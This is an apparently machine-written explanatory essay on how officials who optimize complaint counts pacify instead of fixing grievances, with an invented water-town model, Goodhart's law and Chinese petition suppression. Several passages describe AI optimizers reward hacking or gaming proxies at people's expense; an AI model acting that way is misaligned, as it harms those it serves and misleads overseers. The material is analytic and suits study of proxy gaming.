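# Pacifying Discontent Instead of Redressing Grievances When Governments Optimize Measures of Unrest

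## What separates redress from pacification?

Governments, companies and public agencies measure discontent by counting petitions, protests, complaints and survey answers, and some judge their officials by the results. Those officials can improve the figures by ending what people complain about (redress), or by changing what people feel, say or have on record while the problem continues (pacification). Political scientists have studied this difference in how city agencies respond to protest, sociologists in how injuries do or do not become disputes, and AI researchers in software that optimizes a score.

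An invented town illustrates the difference. Solvent from an old factory site has contaminated the wells that all 10,000 households drink from. A water authority is responsible for the wells, and the regional government judges it solely by the number of complaints it receives each year. So far, 7,000 households have learned that their water is bad and blame the authority, and 3,000 of them have complained. Laying pipes from a clean reservoir would take years and most of the authority's budget.

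### The terms

A *grievance* is a complaint about a condition or decision that the person believes is wrong, whether or not anyone hears of it. The town therefore has 7,000 aggrieved households but only 3,000 complaints on file. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which set out what states and firms owe to people harmed by business, similarly define a grievance as "a perceived injustice". People sometimes resent things that are not wrong, and they can also be harmed without knowing it. The 3,000 households that have never tested their water have an injury but no grievance. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call the steps from injury to dispute naming, blaming and claiming, in which people notice the harm, hold someone responsible for it, and ask that party for a remedy. They describe every step as unstable and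 incomplete, so a complaint can be lost at any of them.

*Redress* means ending, correcting or fairly compensating for the condition people complain about, or showing with true reasons that the complaint is mistaken. *Pacification* means lowering felt, voiced or recorded discontent without changing the condition behind it. Redress does not have to please anyone. For example, a household can get clean water and still be furious about the ten years it went without.

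*Measured discontent* is any count or score that someone uses as evidence of dissatisfaction, here the yearly complaints. It is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, here safe water. The authority is the *optimizer*, whatever chooses actions to improve a score, whether an official, an agency or a software system. Complaints are an unreliable proxy even before anyone games them. The Housing Ombudsman oversees complaints against social landlords in England. Its *Complaint Handling Code*, binding since April 2024, tells landlords not to treat high volumes as a bad sign, since a well-publicised and accessible process produces them. Low volumes may mean that residents cannot complain.

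*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart had monetary policy in mind when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern.

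To apply the law to the town, call the proxy M (fewer complaints) and the goal V (households with safe water). Suppose that before anyone scored complaints, towns across the region with good water had few of them, so M and V rose and fell together. The regional government infers that an authority which pushes M as high as it can will also raise V. But an authority can also raise M by disconnecting the complaints line, which gives no household safe water. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explains, a correlation among past outcomes does not establish that the policy with the best expected M is also the policy with the best expected V.

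Targets can still be useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical results in which optimizing a proxy keeps helping when extreme gaps between the proxy and the goal are rare compared with extreme values of the goal. As such gaps become more common, optimizing the proxy becomes useless and then harmful. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency, and how strongly it applies to complaints depends on what besides good water can make them disappear.

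### Six ways to bring the complaints down

The authority can reduce complaints in several ways. One is *reform*, which means laying water pipes, or fitting and maintaining a filter at each well. Complaints then fall because the water is clean. They may well rise first, because an honest testing programme would tell another 3,000 households what is in their water, and a year of roadworks would prompt complaints too.

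*Persuasion* changes what residents believe or feel about the water. Leaflets describe the solvent levels as normal for the region, and a doctor on local radio says that worry does more harm than the wells. Officials can also plead that they lack the money or authority to act. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968), listed this plea among six tactics a city agency can use to satisfy the wider public without meeting protesters' demands. In his account, the plea persuades because it is partly true, and it makes the protesters look like decent people who do not understand how a city works. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) described a purer case among confidence tricksters. After the swindle, one of them stays with the victim, the "mark", and consoles him until he accepts the loss and goes home quietly without his money. The tricksters call this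 cooling the mark out.

An authority uses *distraction* when it gives people something else to think about, such as a summer festival or a boundary dispute with the next county, without trying to change their opinions about the water. The gestures that Lipsky called symbolic, such as the ribbon-cutting, the mayor's walking tour with the press, and the expensive study, fall somewhere between distraction and persuasion. He thought their main audience was often the general public, whose goodwill the agency needs, and only in part the people with the problem.

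*Co-optation* reduces critics' opposition by giving them a place, a benefit or a hearing inside the institution. For example, the authority invites the organizers of the well protest onto a Water Users' Panel with a small stipend and no say over the budget, and they stop organizing. A panel can also lead to pipes, in which case its members have won something, but a hearing doesn't guarantee that. The United Nations working group on business and human rights notes more generally that an effective process may not produce an effective outcome.

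*Discouragement* makes complaining more expensive, riskier or more tiring, so that fewer aggrieved people speak. The authority accepts complaints only in person, on weekday mornings, with a laboratory report that the household pays for. Then it sends a building inspector to those who complain. The United Nations principles list the usual barriers, including language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal, and an authority can raise any of them while still formally accepting complaints. Delay is another form of discouragement. Lipsky observed that an agency can refer a demand to a study and reasonably expect the protest group to have dissolved before the recommendations arrive.

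The last way is to *falsify the records*, which changes only the count. Residents are as angry as before and complain just as much, but a clerk throws away every third letter. Relabelling complaints has the same effect and looks more respectable. The Housing Ombudsman's code sensibly separates a service request (please fix this) from a complaint (I am unhappy with what you did), but it also requires a landlord to raise a complaint once the resident is dissatisfied with the response to the request. A clerk who still files the fifth angry call about the same well as a "request" is falsifying the records.

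Reform changes the wells, persuasion and distraction change how residents feel, discouragement changes what they say, falsification changes the record, and co-optation changes feelings or speech, depending on the person. Reform can't simply be classed as redress and the other five as pacification, because a resident who is persuaded to stop worrying may have a good reason to stop.

### Hard cases

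Fair compensation can be redress even when the underlying problem remains. Suppose nobody can clean a contaminated aquifer for thirty years, and for as long as the contamination lasts the authority pays each household the full price of delivered water, its medical costs and the lost value of its home. This is redress, because the wrong lay in what the households had to bear, and they no longer bear it. A one-off voucher for a month of bottled water, given in exchange for a signed waiver, is pacification. The difference is whether the remedy matches the harm. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) require reparation in proportion to the gravity of the violation and the harm suffered, including lost opportunities and lost earnings as well as physical injury. They concern gross violations of human rights, which are more serious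 than most complaints to a town hall, but the Housing Ombudsman applies much the same rule to landlords, whose remedies must reflect the impact on the resident. When the harm continues, compensation can be fair if it lets a family stop drinking the water, but it is much harder to defend if the family has to go on drinking it.

Whether an apology redresses a grievance depends on what the wrong was. If residents complain that the authority hid its test results for years, a public admission and apology may be most of what it owes them for that. The General Assembly includes public apology among the forms of reparation and specifies that it should acknowledge the facts and accept responsibility. "We are sorry that residents feel concerned" does neither. The same resolution rightly lists measures to end a continuing violation separately. Even a perfect apology leaves solvent in the wells, so an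 apology alone is pacification when the complaint is about the water.

Suppose 500 households on the far side of a ridge have clean wells but are frightened because they have heard about the town. The authority tests every well, publishes the results and invites people to send samples to a laboratory of their own choosing. Complaints from the ridge stop. Only the residents' beliefs have changed, but this is still redress because their fear was the only problem. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it describes people dropping a false picture of their political opponents because they have seen evidence against it. The paper calls this mechanism "informational rather than persuasive". To count as redress, the reasons people are given must be true and must also show that the complaint is mistaken. A true statement that solvent levels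 in a well have fallen by a tenth since last year fails this test if they are still far above the safe limit.

Suppose the loudest complainant is a woman who holds up a glass of brown water on television, and within a week the authority connects her house to the mains. That redresses her grievance, but nothing has changed for the other 9,999 households. If the story dies and their complaints tail off, the authority has pacified them by redressing her. Counting household by household makes this clear. Lipsky called such gifts token satisfactions and noted that they suit reporters, who can film one rescued tenant far more easily than a general condition. He also explained that an agency cannot simply treat everybody this way, because it handles crisis cases by neglecting routine ones, and expediting every case would leave none with priority. An honest programme with little money also begins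 with a few houses, but it chooses them by need and reaches the rest in turn.

Redress is hardest to judge when a grievance comes with a demand to wrong someone else. Suppose some homeowners want the authority to bar tenants from the town's only clean standpipe. They sincerely believe that sharing it is unjust, so they have a grievance as defined above, and barring the tenants would quiet them. But it would not be redress, because it would wrong the tenants. It would also violate the United Nations principles, which require outcomes and remedies to accord with internationally recognized human rights. The demand has to be justifiable when the tenants' claims are considered too. The authority owes the homeowners a truthful explanation of its refusal, and a second standpipe if the queue is the real problem. If it provides both and they keep complaining, it has still done what redress requires,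 even though its score on the unrest measure has not improved.

An authority that can dismiss complaints as mistaken will be tempted to do so too often. Under the UN principles, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. The same holds for the water authority, so someone outside it has to be able to test the reasons it gives. The complainants' contentment doesn't show that those reasons are sound, partly because people sometimes stop wanting what they have no hope of getting (philosophers call this an adaptive preference).

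### Intent, and why software raises the question

An authority can pacify people without intending to. The official who designed the long complaint form may have wanted to stop fraud, and the doctor on the radio may believe every word, but the wells are still contaminated and complaints have still fallen. Lipsky says that agencies may use his six tactics whether or not they are sincere about responding to protest. Intent matters for blame, but not for deciding whether an authority redressed a grievance or pacified the people who held it. It would be a poor guide anyway, because an authority can arrive at pacification by trial and error. If it tries ten measures and keeps only those that lowered the number of complaints, it may end up with the festival and the long form although nobody decided to leave the wells contaminated.

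Software that chooses actions by their effect on a score follows the same procedure, which is one reason people ask the question about government by AI. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, see such systems as intensifying what bureaucracies have long done. They also see an advantage in having to state a goal formally before a machine can optimize policy for it, because the public can then argue about the goal. In the town, someone would have to write down either "safe water" or "fewer complaints".

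The optimizer's capability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents two theorems about an agent that maximizes a proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the status quo even with a crude proxy. In the town, an understaffed authority with a complaints target might do some good, because it can do little besides mend pumps and answer the telephone. A system that could model each resident would have more ways to reduce complaints, including some that leave the causes unfixed.

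Software also makes it easier to pacify many people at once. Goffman's trickster could console only one mark at a time, and officials have always had to choose whom to visit, flatter or invite onto a panel, but software can write to all 3,000 complainants in an afternoon and tailor each letter to its reader. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), which studies software that rewrites messages between citizens and civil servants, warns that settings that help administrative efficiency may not equally serve citizens' voice. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) raises a similar concern about a system that forecasts civil unrest. The paper expresses hope that governments will use the forecasts to address grievances before people have to march, but concedes that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse them.

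Individual treatment could just as well mean giving people a test result for every well and a true answer to every letter. Whether an optimizer chooses this kind of redress or pacification will depend on what each costs and how much each changes the unrest score.

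## Why would optimizing a measure of discontent favour pacification?

Before a complaint appears in the figures, a condition has to harm someone, that person has to feel aggrieved and say so, and an office has to write it down. Suppose that the condition harms *N* households, that a share *a* of them feel aggrieved, that a share *v* of those speak, and that the office records a share *r* of what they say. The number of recorded complaints is then

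*M* = *N* × *a* × *v* × *r*

Here *M* is the count itself, so the authority wants it low. For the town with the contaminated wells, the count is roughly 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.43 × 1, or 3,000.

Reform lowers *N*, persuasion lowers *a*, discouragement lowers *v* and falsified records lower *r*. Halving any of the four factors halves *M*, so a regional government that looks only at *M* cannot tell which of them changed.

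### How many people each method has to reach

Suppose that in a second invented town, bad water harms 10,000 households. Half of them feel aggrieved, a tenth of those complain, and the authority records every complaint, so the recorded total is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 500. The regional government orders the authority to cut that number to 250, much as superiors in China have judged local officials by the number of petitions.

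Only one harmed household in twenty complains, so an authority that cleans wells without regard to who complained has to clean 5,000 of them to remove 250 complaints. To get the same reduction, it would have to calm 2,500 households through persuasion, discourage 250 from complaining, or have a dishonest clerk lose 250 letters. The later in the chain the authority acts, the fewer people it has to reach, which gives pacification an advantage even before counting the difference in price between a pipe and a leaflet.

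The authority can cancel this head start by fixing the water only for households that complain. If it gives clean water to 250 households that complained, *M* halves, but 9,750 households still have bad water. This targeting is hard to see in the formula because the factors are averages, so *v* falls from 10% to about 5% even though the authority discouraged nobody. The tactic may not work for long, since neighbours who see that complainers get clean water will start to complain.

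### How the authority divides its effort

Cuts to separate factors multiply, so it is easier to compare methods by the log reduction each achieves, because logarithms add. Halving *M* takes a total log reduction of ln 2, or 0.693, however the authority divides it.

Suppose that each unit of log reduction has a constant price, with invented values of 40 for reform, 4 for persuasion and 1 for discouragement. Outside auditors keep the records accurate, so *r* stays at 1. Meeting the target would cost 27.7 by reform, 2.8 by persuasion and 0.7 by discouragement, and mixing the methods saves nothing. An authority that wants to spend as little as possible therefore uses only discouragement. The share who complain drops from 10% to 5%, but all 10,000 households still drink the same water.

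Real costs usually rise as the work goes on. The nearest wells are cheap to fix and the remote ones are not, and a tenth leaflet persuades fewer people than the first. A simple way to represent this is to let the cost grow with the square of the reduction. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, use quadratic costs of this kind for people who manipulate the data that a prediction model relies on. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the log reductions in *N*, *a* and *v*. The authority now minimizes

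40*x*² + 4*y*² + *z*², subject to *x* + *y* + *z* = 0.693

At the cheapest mix, the next small reduction costs the same by every method, because otherwise the authority could save money by shifting effort between them. So 80*x* = 8*y* = 2*z*, which gives *y* = 10*x* and *z* = 40*x*. The total is 51*x*, so *x* = 0.0136, *y* = 0.136 and *z* = 0.544. Each factor's new value is its old value multiplied by *e* to the power of minus its log reduction. The number of harmed households therefore falls from 10,000 to 10,000 × *e*^(−0.0136), or about 9,865.

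| Factor and method | Cost weight | Share of the log reduction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed households, *N* (reform) | 40 | 2% | 10,000 | 9,865 |
| Share aggrieved, *a* (persuasion) | 4 | 20% | 50% | 43.6% |
| Share of those who complain, *v* (discouragement) | 1 | 78% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Share recorded, *r* | fixed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded complaints, *M* | | | 500 | 250 |

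Complaints have halved, and 135 households now have clean water. The number of aggrieved households has fallen by about 13%, from 5,000 to about 4,300, and the share of them that complain has fallen by about 42%. The drop in complaints therefore exaggerates even the fall in anger. Meeting the target by reform alone would have cost 51 times as much.

The proportions stay the same under a tougher target. If the regional government demands that complaints fall to one a year, about 8,850 households still have bad water under the same weights, and by then the score can hardly improve further. The result also holds with equal weights on all three methods, where halving the complaints still leaves about 7,900 households harmed.

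### Goodhart, Campbell and the people who set targets

Central banks had a similar experience with money supply targets. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever monetary aggregate (a measure of the money supply) had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between aggregates and incomes had broken down, seemingly most severely for the aggregates the banks had chosen. He describes his law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, so it doesn't prove that every target must fail.

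Goodhart adds that those who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may not intervene when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome. A count of 250 complaints is good news for the regional government, which may not ask how the authority achieved it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a related law, arguably before Goodhart, according to Manheim and Garrabrant. Campbell's law says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. A clerk who throws away complaint letters corrupts the indicator, while discouraging households from complaining distorts the process, since a complaints office exists so that they can speak.

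### Effort moves to the measured task

This can happen even when officials are honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks. In its main case, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. If the employer rewards one task and cannot measure another, the worker shifts effort to the rewarded one. The paper's leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill basic skills. The paper also cites a 1989 newspaper report about a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

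They prove a stronger result with the example of a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and a job done without care is worth nothing to her. If she offers any bonus for punctuality, he spends no effort on care. The model assumes that people don't mind working up to a point, so if she pays a flat wage, he still does some work and is willing to divide his time as she asks. Her best contract therefore has no bonus for punctuality, even though she values punctuality and can measure it. Similarly, a complaints target may be worse for the regional government than no target, provided the authority is willing to do useful work without one.

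The contractor example is an imperfect fit for complaints, because the contractor's care never shows up in the measure, whereas clean wells do reduce complaints, though less efficiently than the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a case closer to the town's in a note on agents who can manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should set the reward to balance that waste against the genuine work the reward encourages.

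Their model also explains how a target could increase the harm. In the worked example, *N* could only fall, because nothing the authority did took effort away from the wells. If the engineers who maintain the filters spend their days writing leaflets and checking forms instead, clean wells will become contaminated and *N* will rise. A target could also reduce the harm if one task makes another easier. For example, an engineer who visits complainants may learn where the pipes leak. In such cases, the model implies that the reward for the measured task should be larger.

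*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends the multitask result to AI systems, on the grounds that the structure of their performance metric is unusually transparent.

### Which kinds of Goodhart effect apply

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from the goal it stands for, and all four can affect complaint counts.

The *regressional* effect arises because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. If the regional government gives prizes to the towns with the fewest complaints, some of the winners will have patient residents rather than good water. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild, since the winners will still have better water on average than the losers.

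The *extremal* effect appears at unusual scores, where the relationship seen in the ordinary range no longer holds. If one town makes 300 complaints about its water and another makes 600, the second may well have worse water. But a town of 10,000 households that makes no complaints is more likely to have a broken telephone line or frightened residents than perfect water.

A *causal* effect occurs when someone intervenes on the path between the goal and the measure. Bad water leads to complaints when people feel aggrieved and speak up. An authority can change *a* or *v* directly, which changes the count without improving the water. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intermediary intervention. Lowering *r* is what they call metric manipulation.

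*Adversarial* effects involve a second party with goals of its own. This describes the town best, because the regional government sets the target and the authority responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that works through incentives the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their simple model, the agent changes some cause of the measure that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. The share of aggrieved households who speak, *v*, fits this well. While nobody had a reason to deter complainants, *v* may have been much the same everywhere, and complaints did reflect the water.

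These categories describe how the link breaks but not how badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies the damage by what happens to the expected goal as the proxy becomes extreme. The effect is benign if the proxy stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal levels off below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The paper's theorems concern statistical selection, so the comparison is loose, but the worked example looks like a weak effect, because only about 1,150 households have clean water when complaints are down to one a year. An authority that pulled its engineers off the wells would move toward a strong effect.

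### What the count leaves out

Residents want clean water, but they also want to be able to complain without fear or expense, and the authority gets no credit for that under the count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimizer whose objective omits some of what people care about. In its model, resources are limited, so more of one good thing eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could sacrifice a little of it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

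Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from the other two. They note that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake, but show that a serious loss is guaranteed when the attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it indefinitely.

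An easy complaints procedure is more at risk than an attribute the measure omits. Because it raises the count, the authority would have a reason to get rid of it even if it cost nothing to run.

The theorem describes an optimizer that keeps going until it can't improve its score any further. An authority with a target of 250 complaints can stop there, which favours modest targets over an instruction to minimize complaints. But it is hard to decide how modest a target must be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues, about general-purpose AI, that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do damage.

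### When reform wins

Optimizing a measure of discontent favours reform when reform is easier than pacification. This is true of many complaints. For example, replacing the bulb in a street lamp is easier than convincing residents that they prefer the dark. In the worked example, swapping the weights on reform and discouragement, so that reform has a weight of 1 and discouragement 40, reduces the number of harmed households to about 5,800. If the weights on persuasion and discouragement keep their original values, the weight on reform has to fall from 40 to 0.8 before reform accounts for half of the reduction in measured discontent.

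Short terms of office have the opposite effect, because they make reform more costly for the official. An official who will leave in three years pays for the pipes, but a successor gets the credit. Suppose only half the effect of reform shows before the regional government judges the result. The official must then do twice as much for the same visible gain, which with quadratic costs raises the cost weight on reform from 40 to 160. The number of harmed households eventually falls only to about 9,930. If the regional government judges the result while testing and roadworks are still increasing complaints, reform worsens the score, so a cost-minimizing official does none.

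Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar tension in fast-food chains. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee also has a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, whereas a bonus would draw a salaried manager's attention away from it. A departing official with a complaints target is in roughly the same position as a salaried manager with a bonus.

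Discouragement can also backfire. A household visited by the building inspector may become angrier, and so may its neighbours. If every log reduction in *v* causes an equal increase in *a*, discouragement achieves nothing and the authority will drop it. But most of its effort then goes into persuasion, and *N* falls only to about 9,390. Backlash leads to large-scale reform only if persuasion fails as well.

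A measure that is harder to influence has the same limitation. Suppose outsiders survey every household instead of waiting for complaints. The authority can no longer gain by deterring complainants or losing letters, but the answers still depend on how people feel about their water. If the authority has to halve the number of aggrieved households, about 9,390 households will still have bad wells, by the same arithmetic as before.

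The official may also care about the water. Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the usual assumption that people do nothing without incentive pay, and many water engineers would rather fix a well than write a leaflet about it. In the model, such concern lowers the cost weight on reform. Cutting that weight by three quarters, from 40 to 10, still lowers *N* only to about 9,500, so a moderate preference for clean water does little against a large difference in cost. But an official who refuses to deter or mislead anyone has to clean about 5,000 wells or miss the target.

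## What did Chinese officials do when petitions counted against them?

From late 2004, a committee in Beijing ranked China's provinces by how many of their residents came to the capital to complain in ways the authorities disliked. Provinces in turn ranked their cities, and a poor ranking could damage an official's career. Local officials therefore faced much the same target as the invented water authority.

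### Petitioning and the pressure from above

*Petitioning* (xinfang, "letters and visits") is the Chinese practice of taking complaints to state offices, often above the level of the officials they concern. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) describes how the Communist Party built on an old tradition of appealing to the emperor. Nearly every national body has a petition office, with parallel offices down to the county, and the constitution recognizes petitioning as a right. *Stability justice* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) cites an estimate of more than 10 million petitions a year.

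A petitioner in Beijing normally filled in a one-page form at the State Bureau of Letters and Visits, had a short interview and received a referral, usually back to a local office. Petitioners told Li and colleagues that local officials sometimes treated these referrals as waste paper. Petition offices often sent the referrals to the people the petitioner had accused, who could then retaliate.

Party superiors appoint and promote local officials and grade them against a list of targets. Economic growth long mattered most, but stability gained weight as protests increased. *Stability maintenance* (weiwen) is the party-state's system for preventing and containing protest and petitioning. Its harshest rule is the "one-vote veto", under which one failure on stability cancels an official's other achievements. Gui, Yin and Nie (2020), in *Interest articulation, social stability and public governance*,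 date the veto's use in stability maintenance to 1992.

The ranking covered "non-normal" petitioning, which included scattering leaflets in Tiananmen Square or pretending to storm a ministry gate. Police took people who did this to a centre called Majialou and summoned officials from their home areas to collect them. A central committee issued monthly circulars ranking provinces by the number of cases registered at Majialou. Most provinces ranked their prefectures, the level above the county, in the same way, and prefectures pressed county leaders. Many counties assigned each troublesome petitioner to a named official, who signed a contract to keep that person away from Beijing. Yu Jianrong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described this chain of contracts in a 2012 essay translated in The China Story's *China's Rigid Stability*. He wrote that the lowest offices had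 the fewest resources but faced enormous pressure, including a target of "zero petitions".

The pressure often increased as it passed to lower levels of government. Li and colleagues report that a prefectural Party secretary in Henan, who wanted a seat on the province's top committee, feared that rivals would use his poor ranking against him. A county official there admitted that the county had only circulated criticisms and asked for written self-criticisms, even when superiors had demanded firmness, and said that this would no longer be enough.

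Accounts differ on how strictly superiors punished officials over petitions. The human rights group Dui Hua wrote in 2013 that a single petitioner registering in Beijing could seriously harm an official's prospects. Li and colleagues found no evidence that anyone failed an appraisal over one petitioner, but they did find that a Hebei committee had reprimanded six county officials by name for not travelling to the provincial capital to report on the petitioners assigned to them.

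Higher officials also know little about a locality until its petitioners reach them, as Hou, Liu and colleagues point out in *Of Time, Leadership, and Governance*, so they base punishment on "observed" petitions instead of real ones. Superiors could see *M*, the recorded count in the earlier formula, but not whether a low count meant that villagers were content or that they had been kept from petitioning.

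### The surge of 2003 to 2006

Li and colleagues interviewed 30 petitioners, three Beijing police officers and three local officials, and read local speeches and committee documents. Most of the petitioners had taken their complaints as far as Beijing, so the interviews show what officials were willing to do but not how often they did it.

Registrations at the State Bureau were nearly 60% higher in the summer of 2003 than a year earlier, and rose by another 58% in 2004. Li and colleagues doubt that injustice had worsened enough to explain this. They attribute the surge mainly to the new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, who presented themselves as champions of people whom economic reform had left behind. The government had also abolished a detention system that police had used to send petitioners home. If they are right, *v*, the share of aggrieved people who spoke up, rose while the number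 of people harmed stayed much the same. The central government then held local officials responsible for the increase.

Some of those officials worked hard to settle cases, but many avoided them. A man in Jilin asked his city to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance. The city conceded that the demand was not unreasonable and the sum fairly small, but refused because tens of thousands of other retired workers might then ask for the same. Refunding 10,000 of them would have cost 200 million yuan.

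In other cases, officials would have lost their jobs if they had redressed the grievance. A police chief in Guizhou told a farmer whose son had died after a beating in custody that he could not win his case because more than 100 officials would have to be removed if he did. Local leaders also gained little credit for resolving problems left by their predecessors, and they risked making enemies of those predecessors. A revised national regulation in 2005 made redress harder by sending petitioners back to their home provinces for a solution. One man from Hunan had a complaint against authorities in Henan, which officials in Hunan had no power to settle.

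In 2006 the central government threatened local leaders with penalties ranging from smaller bonuses to criminal prosecution. Most of them then turned to what they called "stabilizing" petitioners. They sent staff to catch people before they could register in Beijing, a practice known as *interception*. They held many of these people in "black jails", unofficial lock-ups often in the basements of local governments' Beijing offices. At politically sensitive times, some governments posted guards at petitioners' homes, then at railway and bus stations, and finally in the capital. They sent some of the most persistent petitioners to mental hospitals and labour camps.

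If a petitioner got through anyway, officials could still change the record. They bribed staff at the State Bureau and at Majialou to delete registrations before these became permanent. They also paid Beijing police to hand over detained petitioners without taking them to Majialou, where they would have been counted. Police officers put the payments at 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per person. Keeping one person out of the statistics could cost more than the Jilin refund, but it gave other pensioners no reason to apply for one.

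These methods worked by the centre's measure. In late 2006 the State Bureau recorded its first fall in registrations since its founding in 2000. Police and long-time petitioners estimated that the number of petitioners living in Beijing fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008.

Hou and colleagues asked households in 120 villages across six provinces to recall every petition and every "mass incident", meaning an on-the-spot confrontation. Petitions fell sharply after 2005, while mass incidents almost tripled between 2005 and 2006. Hou and colleagues suspect that repression of petitioners provoked some of the confrontations. The jump falls near the switch between two rounds of the survey, so a change in what villagers remembered might explain part of it. But a general change in memory is unlikely to explain why reported petitions fell while reported confrontations rose. Recorded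 mass incidents nationwide also rose, from about 90,000 in 2006 to 180,000 in 2010.

### Inside the township office

Wang (2016), in *Managing Social Stability*, studied one town government through its meeting memos from March 2001 to October 2007, its annual work reports and interviews with officials. The officials tried to contain discontent instead of resolving it, which Wang attributes to two causes. The central government protected petitioners' rights because it wanted the information petitions provided, but it also pressed local officials to discourage petitioning. The evaluation system also led officials to think short-term and put avoiding penalties ahead of solving problems. Memos written at the time are better evidence of officials' priorities than later recollections, though one town cannot represent the tens of thousands of others.

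Hou and colleagues tested the effect of short-term thinking on a larger sample. They compared township Party secretaries who had come from county government or above ("outsiders") with those who had risen locally. Townships run by outsiders had more petitions. Outsiders were more likely to end a petition by coercion and less likely to settle cases that had begun before they arrived. When an outsider worked alongside a locally promoted township head, the difference in the number of petitions was no longer statistically significant.

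This fits the earlier calculation about the official who will leave in three years, but the comparison has weaknesses. County leaders may send outsiders to townships that already have trouble. The study describes this as unlikely to be the rule but acknowledges that the direction of causation is uncertain. It also classed settlements as coercive partly according to whether villagers thought them unfair. Local secretaries served only about 20% longer than outsiders (about seven months), which seems too little to explain the whole difference. Ambition and ties to the place probably matter as well.

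### Feelings, relatives and money

Officials also tried to change how petitioners felt. For *Maintaining Social Stability without Solving Problems*, Rui Hou (2019) observed frontline staff in a Beijing petition bureau. Petition offices are inefficient at meeting petitioners' demands, and Hou argues that managing petitioners' emotions has become one of the staff's core functions. Staff defused, constrained or reshaped those emotions. This is pacification if the grievance, such as a demolished house, goes unremedied, but a patient hearing can also be part of what officials owe someone they have treated with contempt. Hou's observations in one bureau show how staff did this work, but not how many petitioners gave up because of it.

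Such work can be slow. Feng and Zeng cite a study of social workers in Shanghai who spent years building ties with army veterans before the two sides agreed about pensions and welfare. Officials can apply pressure faster through relatives. Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien, in *Relational Repression in China* (2013), describe how officials identify a protester's relatives, friends and neighbours and send them to persuade the protester to stop. These people can lose pay or even their jobs if they fail, so a protester who continues may harm someone close. The method works best when the ties are close, and it achieved little with many participants in a 2005 environmental protest in Zhejiang.

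Officials also bought people off. The sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang, quoted by Gui and colleagues, describe grassroots governments bargaining over cash with workers, farmers and homeowners, and using violence only when that failed. In the cases Li and colleagues studied, officials usually began with coercion or threats, then offered a modest sum, labelled as poverty relief, on condition that the petitioning stopped. The order may differ because Li and colleagues studied people who had reached Beijing, and local bargaining has often already failed to satisfy such petitioners.

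Welfare can serve the same purpose. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that local officials directed Dibao, China's main cash benefit for the poor, towards people they considered likely to cause trouble. The benefit also gave officials a reason to keep visiting and watching them. Some recipients were surely poor enough to deserve the money, but distributing it by perceived threat leaves less for equally poor people who pose none. Pan argues that refusing people the benefit can also provoke unrest.

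### Why paying the persistent brings more petitions

Gui and colleagues explain the effect with a game-theory model in which a government project harms every citizen equally, but some find petitioning more burdensome than others. Petitioners are more likely to succeed when there are more of them, so each person who drops out lowers the others' chances. The government can exploit this by buying people off one group at a time, starting with those who find petitioning most burdensome.

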